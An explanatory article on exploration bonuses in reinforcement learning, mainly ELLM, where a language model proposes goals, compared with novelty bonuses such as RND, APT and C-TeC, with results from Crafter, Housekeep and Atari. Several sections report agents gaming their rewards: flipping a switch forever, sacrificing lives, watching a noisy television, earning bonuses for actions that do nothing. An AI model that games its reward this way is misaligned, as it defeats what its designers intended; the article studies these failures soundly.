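# Exploration bonuses for reaching goals that a language model proposes, and how they shape an agent's behaviour

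## Why agents are rewarded for exploring

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. An exploration bonus is extra reward for trying things out. Designers add it to the task's reward, or train the agent on it alone for a while, because an agent that acts at random may never come across anything the task rewards. Older bonuses mostly reward novelty, such as reaching a place the agent has not seen before. A newer kind rewards actions that resemble a goal a language model has suggested after reading a description of the agent's situation. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, ELLM (Exploring with LLMs). The agent learns to do whatever the bonus rewards, which may differ from what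 the designers intended.

### Agents, policies and returns

An agent's environment is everything it interacts with. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the two as taking turns. The agent chooses an action, the environment responds with an observation, and the agent uses the observation to update its internal state before choosing again. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training consists of changing that rule. In the simplest models, the observation reveals the whole state of the environment, but in most of the games below it shows only a part, such as the ground near the player.

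In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of four squares, numbered 0 to 3, with a lamp on square 3. The state is the number of the square the agent is on. The agent has two actions, left and right, and moving left from square 0 leaves it in place. Reaching the lamp earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). Every other step earns 0.

The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards counting for less. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes the return in the usual way, which in slightly simplified notation is

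G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after it, and γ the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight to the lamp collects 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. An agent that goes one square forward, one back and then straight on needs five moves, and its return falls to 0.9⁴, about 0.66. If γ were 0, only the next reward would count, and both actions from square 0 would have a value of 0. Distant rewards count more as γ approaches 1.

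An untrained agent starts with no information about where the lamp is. It has to explore, by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and exploit, by using what it has already found. A common compromise is the ε-greedy scheme, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently estimates to be best. This is enough in the corridor, where even an agent that moves purely at random reaches the lamp after twelve moves on average and can then learn from having reached it.

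### What goes wrong when reward is rare

In most interesting tasks, an agent acting at random rarely earns a reward. Suppose a task gives a reward only after ten correct choices in a row, and the agent has 20 actions to choose from each time. A random agent succeeds once in 20¹⁰ tries, or roughly once in ten trillion. A simulator running a million tries a second would need about four months, on average, to produce the first success. Until then, the agent can't use its failures to improve its policy, because a try with nine correct choices earns the same zero as a try with none. Researchers call such a reward sparse.

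Salimans and Chen (2018) explain in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that if the first reward requires N exact actions, each of which the agent takes with some fixed probability, the time needed to find that reward grows exponentially with N. In their toy example, an agent walks along a cliff in the dark. At every position, one of two actions moves it forward and the other sends it over the edge and back to the start. An agent acting at random needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the end, which is about a thousand for ten positions and about a trillion for forty.

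The standard real example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a labyrinth of rooms and collects keys and treasure. To get the first key, the player must climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) notes that the agent chooses among 18 actions every four frames. It must complete every stage of the route, so the probabilities multiply, and Salimans and Chen put the rate of reward under uniformly random play at about once in half a million steps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN, a widely used algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the return of each action, still scored 0 with ε-greedy exploration after 200 million frames. *First return, then explore*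 (2020) reports that the Go-Explore algorithm passed the human world record of 1.2 million points, so the game is now a historical benchmark for exploration methods.

Some ways of dealing with sparse reward need no bonus. Salimans and Chen recorded one human playthrough and started the agent just short of a reward, then moved the starting point back as the agent mastered each stretch. With this method, learning time on the cliff walk grew with the square of N instead of exponentially, and the agent scored 74,500 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 71,500 in the recording. But the method requires a person to play the game first and a simulator that can restart from any chosen moment. Designers can also write a denser reward by hand, such as a small reward for each ladder, but Du and colleagues point out that this takes a great deal of engineering in all but the simplest cases. A general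 exploration bonus is appealing because it might spare people both kinds of work.

### Adding a bonus

Two kinds of reward are now in play. The task reward defines what the designers want done; papers also call it the extrinsic or environment reward. The exploration bonus exists to make the agent explore, and papers often call it intrinsic reward. When an agent receives both, its reward at each step is

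r = r_task + β × r_bonus

where β is a number the designers choose to set the weight of the bonus. In the corridor, let the bonus be 1 for every square the agent enters for the first time in an episode, and let β be 0.1. The first step to the right now earns 0.1 at once, well before the agent has ever seen the lamp. In four squares this hardly matters, but in a corridor of four thousand the agent would have a reason to keep going.

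In the other arrangement, the designers first train the agent on the bonus alone, a phase known as pretraining, and add the task reward only afterwards. They can then continue to train the same network on the task reward, or they can freeze the pretrained policy and train a new agent that takes some of its exploratory actions from the frozen policy instead of picking them at random. Du and colleagues tried both methods. Pretraining makes sense when the designers don't yet know the task, or when they want to use one round of exploration for several tasks.

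Du and colleagues expect an agent trained with an exploration bonus to do well on the task if the bonus is both easier to optimise than the task reward and well aligned with it, so that the behaviour that earns the most bonus also earns the most task reward. They offer this as a rule of thumb for design and do not prove it. Both conditions are necessary. For example, a bonus identical to the task reward would be perfectly aligned with it but would not help, because the agent would receive it just as rarely.

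A bonus that is very easy to optimise can cause the opposite failure. For example, the corridor could have a light switch on square 0, and the agent could have a third action that flips it and earns a bonus of 1. With β = 0.2 and no time limit, flipping the switch for ever has a return of 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, while walking to the lamp has a return of 0.81, so the best policy under the combined reward never leaves square 0. Lowering β below 0.081 makes the walk worthwhile again. In pretraining, however, there is no task reward to balance against the bonus, so the agent learns to flip the switch.

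### Reward hacking

The agent at the switch is a small case of reward hacking, which in ordinary use means scoring highly on the written reward in a way its designers did not intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the idea. The paper distinguishes the true reward, which captures what people want, from a proxy, the imperfect substitute on which the agent trains. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper's best-known example is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect power-ups and ignores the race.

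Skalse and colleagues also give the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. Suppose the proxy reward counts only the attic. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, by 1 to 0, although the true rewards are 1 and 2. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable if at least one such reversal exists. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen but produces no reversal. An incomplete reward can therefore be safe, but it is hard to tell by looking whether a particular one is.

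Skalse and colleagues show that when an agent can choose any policy, including those that pick actions partly at random, a proxy reward cannot be hacked only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Nearly every exploration bonus is hackable in this sense. Training may still not find the bad policies, and Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition, in which an agent has hacked its reward when training on the proxy leaves it with less true reward than some baseline policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic task.

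A task reward can be a faulty proxy even without a bonus, and an agent that explores better is also better at finding its flaws. In the Montezuma's Revenge experiments in *First return, then explore*, losing a life did not reduce the score, and one version of the agent learned to sacrifice lives to bypass hazards or return to a room's entrance faster.

### Comparing texts by their embeddings

Giving a bonus for reaching goals proposed in words requires a way to check whether what the agent did matches what the language model suggested. The wording will rarely be identical. For example, one description might be "chop the tree" and the other "cut down a tree". The usual solution is to compare their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or an image, and the network is trained so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Du and colleagues used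 a network called SentenceBERT for this.

Cosine similarity then measures how nearly two embeddings a and b point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but the invented ones here have two. Let "chop the tree" be (4, 3) and "cut down a tree" be (3, 4). The products add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and each list has length 5, so the similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96. Let "drink water" be (−3, 4). Its products with (4, 3) are −12 and 12, so its similarity to "chop the tree" is 0 and the two arrows are at a right angle. Similarity ranges from 1 for arrows in the same direction to −1 for arrows in opposite directions. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves the similarity at 0.96 because the arrows' lengths don't affect it.

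A similarity reward is an exploration bonus computed from the similarity a neural network assigns to two descriptions, one of the agent's action and one of the goal. The reward therefore depends on how well a person or program describes the action, and on which descriptions the network scores as similar.

### The test worlds

Besides Montezuma's Revenge, three environments recur in this research. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft but simpler. The player sees only the nearby part of a randomly generated map and must eat, drink, sleep and fend off monsters. The game has 22 achievements arranged in a tree. For example, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron. The furnace requires stone, and collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe.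 The task reward is +1 the first time the player unlocks each achievement in an episode, plus 0.1 for each health point gained and minus 0.1 for each one lost. An episode ends at death or after 10,000 steps. Hafner's version has 17 actions. Du and colleagues added many verb-and-noun pairs, such as "eat zombie", so that their agents could also attempt actions that make no sense.

*Housekeep*, by Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022), puts a simulated robot in an untidy house and does not tell it which objects are out of place. To set the standard of tidiness, 372 people judged where objects from a collection of 1,799 household items belong. The robot moves in small steps, such as 25 centimetres forward or a turn of ten degrees, so even one sensible act takes many actions. The full benchmark misplaces three to five objects per episode in houses of several rooms, while Du and colleagues used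 a reduced version with four single-room scenes and five misplaced objects in each.

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987, displayed in text characters. In *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues turned it into a research environment with 93 actions. The player must descend through more than 50 randomly generated levels, retrieve an amulet and escape with it. A winning game can run to hundreds of thousands of steps, and *BALROG* (2024) lists sparse reward as one reason agents that learn from scratch do badly. The game also prints messages about much of what happens, which language-based methods can use. Küttler and colleagues recommended comparing agents by the in-game score because they thought a win was out of reach for the foreseeable future, but they warned that expert players can win while keeping the score low.

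## Bonuses for novelty and the behaviour they produce

The corridor bonus described earlier gave the agent a fixed reward for every square it entered for the first time in an episode. Most novelty bonuses refine this idea by giving larger rewards for states that are rarer in the agent's experience. They differ mainly in how they measure rarity.

### Counting visits

The simplest method keeps a tally. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s during training, the bonus for arriving there is

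r_bonus = 1 / √N(s)

With a bonus of 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The bonus shrinks with every visit but never reaches zero, so the agent favours the states it has visited least. Some versions use 1/N(s), which falls faster.

Counting visits works only if states repeat. An agent that sees a game as images will meet most of them only once, because any small movement on screen makes a new image, so almost every image earns the full bonus. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes one way round this, the pseudo-count. A model estimates how probable each image is given the earlier ones, and the method derives a count from changes in that estimate. A new image can then have a count above zero if it resembles familiar ones. DQN scored 0 in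 Montezuma's Revenge with ε-greedy exploration, but with a pseudo-count bonus it explored 15 rooms and reached a best return of 6,600.

### Predicting a random network

Burda and colleagues avoid counting altogether. Their method, random network distillation (RND), uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). The predictor network trains on the observations the agent has collected and learns to produce the same list. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

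r_bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's output is arbitrary and serves only to give the predictor something to learn. The predictor learns it well only for observations like those it has trained on, so a large error marks an unfamiliar observation. Burda and colleagues tested this by training a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with one other digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as that digit's share of the training data grew. In a game, the agent receives a bonus for finding observations unlike its past ones, and the bonus fades as the predictor improves.

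With the RND bonus and no task reward, agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and one run found 21. With the task reward added, the average final score was 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same training algorithm without the bonus and 4,753 for the average human. The bonus did not help in every game; in Pitfall!, for example, agents found no positive reward with or without it.

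Burda and colleagues also let the return from the bonus continue across episodes, and the agents explored more rooms. If that return had stopped at "game over", an agent would have avoided a risky jump even when a new room lay beyond it. The return from the task reward still stopped at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect a reward near the start, die deliberately and repeat the cycle for ever.

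The bonus also produced unintended behaviour. Once an agent had collected all the task reward it could reliably get, it often began to play with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus for such moments stays high because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

RND was much weaker at long plans. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, even though opening them would give an immediate reward. The bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh that reward, and the agents rarely found the solution. Later work has concentrated on the bonus itself. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), for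 example, samples the target's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

### Distance from neighbours and the edge of the known

A state can also count as novel if its embedding lies far from those of other states. *Behavior From the Void* (2021) builds a bonus on this idea, called APT (active pre-training):

r_bonus = log(c + (1/k) Σ ‖z − z_j‖^d)

Here z is the embedding of the state, the z_j are its k nearest neighbours, d is the number of entries in each embedding and c is a constant set to 1. Suppose each embedding is a single number, so d is 1, and the three nearest neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 3. The average distance is 2 and the bonus is log 3, about 1.1. If all three neighbours coincide with the state, the bonus is log 1, or 0.

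*APS* (2021) explains that the neighbours come from a batch of stored experience, and that the sum of such terms over the batch estimates the entropy of the visited states, a measure of how widely they are spread. The agent therefore seeks out regions of the embedding space that it has rarely visited. The bonus for a region falls with more visits, but it need not fall to zero everywhere, because the states in a fixed-size batch stay some distance apart as long as the agent keeps its visits spread out.

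*BeBold* (2020), an early version of the method now known as NovelD, pays for the rise in novelty from one state to the next:

r_bonus = max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0)

When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a bonus of 1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), where N is the number of visits to a state, or zero if the difference is negative. A step from a state with 100 visits to one with a single visit earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, while the step back, or a step between two equally new states, earns nothing. The method gives the bonus only on the first visit to a state in each episode, since otherwise the agent could collect it repeatedly by crossing the same boundary back and forth. In large environments, where counts are impractical, the RND error replaces 1/N. The bonus steers the agent to the edge of explored territory and fades at each crossing once the states on both sides are familiar.

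### The noisy television

An older kind of prediction bonus asks what will happen next. A network g takes the current observation x and the action a, and predicts the features φ(x′) of the next observation. The bonus is its error:

r_bonus = ‖g(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents collected more game reward than a random agent in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on the features used. In Breakout, each hit with the ball leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, while losing the last life restores the original wall, which the network can already predict. The agent therefore learned to keep the ball in play. When agents trained on the bonus played both sides in Pong, the rallies eventually grew so long that the game emulator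 stopped responding to the players.

This bonus can mislead the agent because some events can never be predicted. For example, a television might turn black (0) or white (1) at random whenever the agent presses a button. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 at every press, however long the network trains. Like the light switch in the corridor, the button keeps giving the agent a bonus for ever. A new room may give a larger bonus at first, but that bonus shrinks as the network learns to predict the room, and eventually the television gives the largest bonus. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies watching the television as reward hacking, because the agent maximises its reward without learning anything of value.

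Burda and colleagues tested the television's effect in a simulated maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the goal in any trial, whereas agents that also received the prediction bonus typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added the television and an action that changed its channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

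The same problem can arise in ordinary games. In the RND experiments, the Atari emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, a standard way to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Burda and colleagues found that an agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation ended up oscillating between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, because it could not predict whether one more step would take it across the boundary. This agent averaged 400 points, against 8,152 for RND. The comparison is unusually clean because the two agents differed only in what the bonus network had to predict.

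RND avoids this problem because its target always gives the same output for the same observation, so the output to be predicted has no randomness. But RND is still vulnerable to a screen that shows a different image each time, because every image is new and gives the predictor something new to learn. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that agents using visit counts reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds. A screen with endless new images, however, would produce endless states with a count of one. APT is also vulnerable if its embeddings place those images far apart.

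Another proposed defence was to keep only features that help a network infer which action the agent took. These features should leave out anything the agent cannot influence, such as a television across the room. The defence fails when the agent can control the television, as it could in the maze.

The oldest remedy for the noisy-television problem, from the early 1990s, rewards the agent for reducing its prediction error instead of for the error itself. Static never becomes easier to predict, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. Burda and colleagues consider such methods hard to scale because they need a lot of computation. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new version called Learning Progress Monitoring, but still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

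### Rewarding unpredictable futures

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, look further ahead than the next observation. Their method, C-TeC, takes a moment from a stored run, consisting of a state s and an action a, and then picks a later state s_f from the same run, with nearer ones more likely. One network turns the moment into an embedding φ(s, a), and another turns the later state into ψ(s_f). Training pulls these two embeddings together and pushes φ(s, a) away from later states that belong to other moments, a technique known as contrastive learning. The bonus is the distance that remains:

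r_bonus = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(s_f)‖

The bonus is large when the networks find it hard to connect a moment with what followed. If the embeddings were perfect, its average would be, up to a constant scale,

H(s_f | s, a) + E[log p(s_f)]

The first term, an entropy, is larger when the moment can lead to many different futures. The second is larger when those futures are common in the stored experience. The bonus therefore rewards the agent for going where many outcomes are possible, provided it has seen those outcomes before.

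Mohamed and colleagues argue that a bonus for unpredictable futures does not draw the agent back to the television. Static drawn from the same distribution at every step doesn't help the networks match a moment to its future, so training leaves it out of the embeddings. They tested this in a 256-by-256 grid with a noisy region, and the agent covered the whole grid. They compared it only with full coverage, not with agents using other bonuses, so the test does not establish how much better C-TeC copes with noise than the alternatives.

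The broader comparisons tested C-TeC against rival bonuses on three simulated robots: a four-legged "ant" in a maze, a humanoid in a U-shaped maze and an arm that moves a cube between bins. C-TeC reached more distinct states on all three than RND, APT and a bonus for errors in predicting the next state. The humanoid learned to escape its maze by jumping over the wall with C-TeC, but with none of the other bonuses. Without any task reward, C-TeC also unlocked more achievements than the rival bonuses in Craftax-Classic, a survival game much like Crafter. Compared with ETD, a 2025 method that also uses contrastive learning, C-TeC did better in Crafter and with the humanoid, equally well with the ant and worse with the arm.

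Mohamed and colleagues suggest that C-TeC may do well because its bonus does not fade to zero. Yuan had earlier criticised count-based and prediction-error bonuses for fading, since an agent has no further incentive to explore once its bonus is gone.

### Measuring novelty in words

All of these bonuses depend on which states count as different. In a realistic three-dimensional scene, a step to the left changes almost every pixel, although nothing of interest has happened. *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Roy and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring the novelty of descriptions instead. A caption such as "a TV with no signal" stays the same whatever the pattern of static, so it soon stops being novel. Captions also tend to omit the exact viewpoint and lighting, but they distinguish holding a cup from standing beside it.

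Tam and colleagues tested the idea in Playroom, a simulated house full of toys and furniture, where agents had to lift a named object, put one on a bed or tray, or find a particular toy in a house with several rooms. A program wrote captions from the simulator's internal state. The captions were used only to calculate the bonus, and the agents acted on images. With RND applied to captions instead of images, agents learned the lifting task 33% faster. They had solved the putting task by the time the agents with image-based RND began to learn it.

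Tam and colleagues trained a network to caption what the agent saw, and used its error as the bonus. Captions might help merely because there are fewer of them than there are images, so they repeated the experiment with scrambled captions. Each caption appeared about as often as before, but was now assigned to images by random visual features instead of meaning. Agents with scrambled captions still learned to lift objects faster than agents with image-based RND, but they failed at the putting and finding tasks, where agents with true captions did better. Having fewer categories therefore helps with an easy task, but harder tasks also need the categories to follow the meaning of the scene.

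Few environments come with a program that writes captions, so Tam and colleagues also used image networks that other researchers had trained on pictures with human captions. These networks give similar embeddings to images that people describe similarly. The bonus was the distance from a state's embedding to its nearest neighbours earlier in the episode. Language-based embeddings of captions or images reduced the experience agents needed by 50–70% for lifting and putting tasks and by 18–38% for finding tasks, compared with embeddings learned from the agent's own experience. In City, a simulated town 270 metres square with no task reward, agents covered up to three times the area with caption embeddings, and twice the area with image embeddings.

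A control experiment used an image network trained to name single objects. This network helped somewhat with lifting and putting but made exploration worse in the finding task, where scenes contain many objects. This suggests that the benefit comes partly from the captions, not only from pretraining on many pictures. Mu and colleagues (2022) worked on the same idea at about the same time. Tam and colleagues describe that work as using hand-written annotations from BabyAI, a grid world with language instructions, to improve exploration in two-dimensional environments.

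### Composing goals from known phrases

Language can also describe things an agent has not done yet. In IMAGINE, a method by Colas and colleagues (2020), a simulated partner describes what the agent has just achieved, and the agent learns to treat these descriptions as goals. It then combines phrases it knows into new goals. For example, an agent that has learned "grasp the cat", "grasp the plant" and "grow the plant" can swap the nouns and try to "grow the cat". RND and APT, by contrast, can score a state only after the agent has reached it.

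Du and colleagues cite IMAGINE as one of the rare cases in which an agent that uses language does more than follow instructions. However, it can only form new goals by recombining what its partner has described, which does not reliably produce sensible goals. The same swap that yields "grow the cat" can yield "grow the lamp", which the agent may attempt many times before giving up.

### Novel but useless

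Du and colleagues object that the novelty an agent finds may be worthless. They argue that even an agent that measures novelty in words could keep going through unique arrangements of the furniture in a house. Ten pieces of furniture in ten places can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. If the captions say what stands where, each arrangement earns a bonus for a new description, and an agent that tried one a minute would keep earning bonuses for almost seven years. Better captions stop television static from earning bonuses, but they do not solve this problem, because each arrangement really is different and can be described.

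The Atari results are only limited evidence against the objection. Agents that sought only unpredictable events earned a good deal of game reward, but Burda and colleagues suggest this is because game designers lay out levels so that a player who keeps finding new things also makes progress. Houses aren't arranged for that purpose, so the result may not carry over to them. Even in some Atari games, such as Ice Hockey, the agent did worse than one acting at random.

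Du and colleagues point out that people exploring an unfamiliar game expect keys to open doors and ladders to be climbable, and that they explore much less effectively when the game's graphics no longer suggest such uses. A bonus based on visit counts uses none of this knowledge. It gives the same reward for walking into lava as for drinking water if the agent has done neither before.

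## How a language model proposes goals

Language models learn a good deal about what is useful or dangerous from the text they train on. ELLM draws on this knowledge by using a language model as its goal proposer. The agent earns a bonus only for doing what the model has suggested, so the suggestions determine which skills the bonus encourages.

### From a game screen to a list of goals

Du and colleagues say the goals should be diverse, sensible and feasible in the current situation. A diverse set is more likely to include something close to the eventual task. A sensible goal is "chop a tree" rather than "drink a tree", and it is feasible only when a tree is in view. A language model could meet the first two requirements without any information about the game in progress, but it needs a description of the scene to meet the third.

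In Crafter, a small program called the state captioner writes this description. It reads every visible square from the simulator and names each kind of object once. It then adds the items the player is carrying and any need that is running low. For example, it describes the player as hungry when food drops below its maximum of 9.

The caption is the only part of the prompt that changes. The prompt begins with eight verbs the player can use (sleep, eat, attack, chop, drink, place, make and mine) but doesn't list any nouns. It then gives an instruction to suggest the best actions based on what the player sees and carries, followed by two worked examples. In one example, the player sees water, grass, a cow and a diamond, faces the grass and carries a plant. The suggestions are to drink the water, chop the grass, attack the cow and place the plant. The prompt ends with the new caption and the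 question "What do you do?" The language model, OpenAI's Codex, continues the text with a list in the same format, such as "chop tree" and "attack skeleton".

ELLM removes any goal the agent has achieved in the current episode. The agent then takes one action, a second captioner describes what happened, and the agent earns a bonus if this description is similar enough to one of the remaining goals. The next step starts with a new caption.

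Such a list can help the agent a lot, because this version of Crafter adds verb-and-noun pairs that bring the number of possible actions to 260, most of them useless.

### Yes-or-no questions

In Housekeep, a program can list every possible goal in advance by pairing each object with each place the robot could put it, so Du and colleagues used a language model only to judge the goals. For each pair, they asked text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, whether the object belonged in that place. The prompt gave three examples: a dirty spoon does not belong on a chair, a mixing bowl belongs in a dishwasher, and a clean sock belongs in a drawer. ELLM accepted a placement if the model gave "Yes" a higher probability than "No". The robot could then earn a bonus for picking up an object that was not yet in an accepted place, and another for putting it in one.

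This method can't produce a goal outside the list, and each answer concerns only one object and one place, so the answer remains usable when the rest of the room changes. But the method works only if somebody can list the goals first. The number of questions also grows quickly, since five objects and twenty places require a hundred. The open-ended question in Crafter needs no such list, but Codex can suggest things the game doesn't permit, such as building a house.

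### The quality of the goals in Crafter

Du and colleagues sorted Codex's suggestions into four groups. Good goals were sensible, suited the situation and could be achieved in the game. The other three groups were goals that were not sensible (mining grass or attacking a plant), not feasible at that moment (making a crafting table without wood) or impossible under the game's rules (placing lava). They also tried a second prompt, which had only two example goals but added nine detailed instructions. The table shows each group's share of the goals that Codex suggested and of the goals for which agents earned a bonus.

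| Kind of goal | First prompt, suggested | First prompt, rewarded | Second prompt, suggested | Second prompt, rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Not sensible | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Not feasible at that moment | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Impossible in the game | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

With the first prompt, goals that were not sensible made up 16.4% of the suggestions but 32.4% of the rewarded goals, mainly because an agent earns a bonus only for goals it can achieve. It can never place lava, and it can't drink water when there is none nearby, so these suggestions are almost never rewarded. But an agent can easily earn a bonus for mining grass, because the program counts a goal as achieved when the agent attempts the action in front of the right object, even if the attempt has no effect.

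This accounts for only part of the increase. If agents had achieved the same proportion of good goals as of goals that were not sensible, the latter would have made up 16.4 / (16.4 + 64.9), or about 20%, of the rewarded goals. The rest may come from the once-per-episode filter, which gives an agent nothing for achieving the same goal again in an episode, however often Codex suggests it. Only 15 of the 51 different actions Codex suggested were good, so it must have repeated them often for them to make up 64.9% of all suggestions. The number of different poor suggestions therefore affects their share of the rewards more than their share of the suggestions.

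The people who wrote the prompt also suggested some of the good goals. Agents earned a bonus for ten different good actions, and six of these were among the seven example goals in the first prompt. The results therefore don't show how many useful goals Codex would have found without those examples.

The second prompt reduced that help, and the suggestions became much worse. The share of impossible suggestions rose from 5.0% to 24.5%, even though the prompt included an instruction not to suggest impossible or undesirable actions. More than half of the rewarded goals were now not sensible. Even so, agents unlocked about as many achievements during pretraining as before, and Du and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the suggestions is not perfectly correlated with success. This is probably because a silly goal wastes few actions in Crafter. The agent spends one action on mining grass,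 collects the bonus and has no reason to do it again in that episode. A silly goal could do more harm where each attempt takes many moves or can break something.

### The quality of the goals in Housekeep

In Housekeep, the language model's answers were checked against placements that people had judged correct. Across the four tasks, text-davinci-002 accepted 85.7%, 87.5%, 50% and 66.7% of the correct placements. It was better at spotting wrong placements, rejecting 93.8%, 90.1%, 94.0% and 87.6% of them.

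Most placements are wrong, so even these high rejection rates let many wrong ones through. Suppose a room has 100 possible pairs of objects and places, of which 8 are correct. At the rates for the second task, the model would accept 7 of the 8 correct placements and about 9 of the 92 wrong ones. More than half of the resulting goals would be wrong, even though the model answered about 90% of the questions correctly.

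Some of these errors are debatable. The model accepted a vase on the living-room table and rejected a pan in the living-room cabinet, but the official answers were the opposite. Du and colleagues consider such answers from the model reasonable and suggest that the people who supplied the official answers probably disagreed with one another.

### Skills the model never suggests

Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe, so ELLM gave the agent no bonus for making one. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to get the furnace, the diamond and everything else that requires stone. It could still make one if it happened to choose that action out of 260 while it had wood and stood near a table, but the bonus would not encourage it to do so again.

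The prompt may have contributed to the gap. It listed verbs but not nouns, and the caption named only things the player could see or was carrying. The caption didn't mention a pickaxe before the player had made one, so Codex had to propose one without that cue. The way the program counted successes added to the problem. Agents occasionally earned the bonus for the later goal, "mine stone", by striking stone without a pickaxe, which produced no stone and didn't require them to learn the necessary skill.

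Failing to suggest a useful goal can therefore do more damage than suggesting a silly one. Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently prevent the agent from learning a key skill. They propose four remedies: adding a novelty bonus such as RND, telling the model what the agent has already achieved, putting facts about the game into the prompt, and training the model further on data from the task. Only the novelty bonus could reward a skill that the language model still fails to mention.

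### Biased suggestions

Language models are also prone to social stereotypes, and Du and colleagues warn that an agent could learn harmful behaviour from a reward based on those stereotypes. There is little opportunity for this in Crafter or the Housekeep tasks, but in a real home a model might suggest putting the toolbox in the son's room and the cleaning things in the daughter's, and a robot would get a bonus for doing either.

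The researchers suggest three precautions, none of which they tested. Designers could filter harmful suggestions before they become goals, put guidelines in the prompt, or ask the model only yes-or-no questions about a carefully restricted list. A filter that checks one goal at a time would probably miss the toolbox example, because the stereotype is visible only when the goals are considered together. Guidelines alone may not be enough, since nearly a quarter of the suggestions from the second Crafter prompt were impossible despite an instruction to avoid such suggestions.

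### The cost of asking

Asking the language model for new goals at every step of a five-million-step training run would take about 27 hours at 0.02 seconds per query. Du and colleagues estimate that it would also cost thousands of dollars. Smaller versions of GPT-3 would have been cheaper, but agents performed worse with them in early experiments.

The researchers solved this by caching: they stored each prompt with its answer and reused the answer when the same prompt came up again. They shared the cache between runs, and by the end of the project a run made almost no new queries. The simple captions help because they leave out where most objects are and how many there are, so many different screens produce the same prompt.

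But a cached answer stays the same as the agent improves. The prompt contains no record of the agent's skills, so an agent that has just learned to chop trees gets the same suggestions as one that has practised for a million steps. The once-per-episode filter removes goals the agent has achieved, but only until the next episode.

### Newer models

Much stronger language models have replaced Codex and text-davinci-002, which were current in 2022. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) describes DLLM, a method that asks a language model for five goals every ten steps in Crafter. Agents did better with goals from GPT-4 than with goals from GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 more consistently suggested goals that helped exploration. This fits the earlier finding that larger models make better suggestions.

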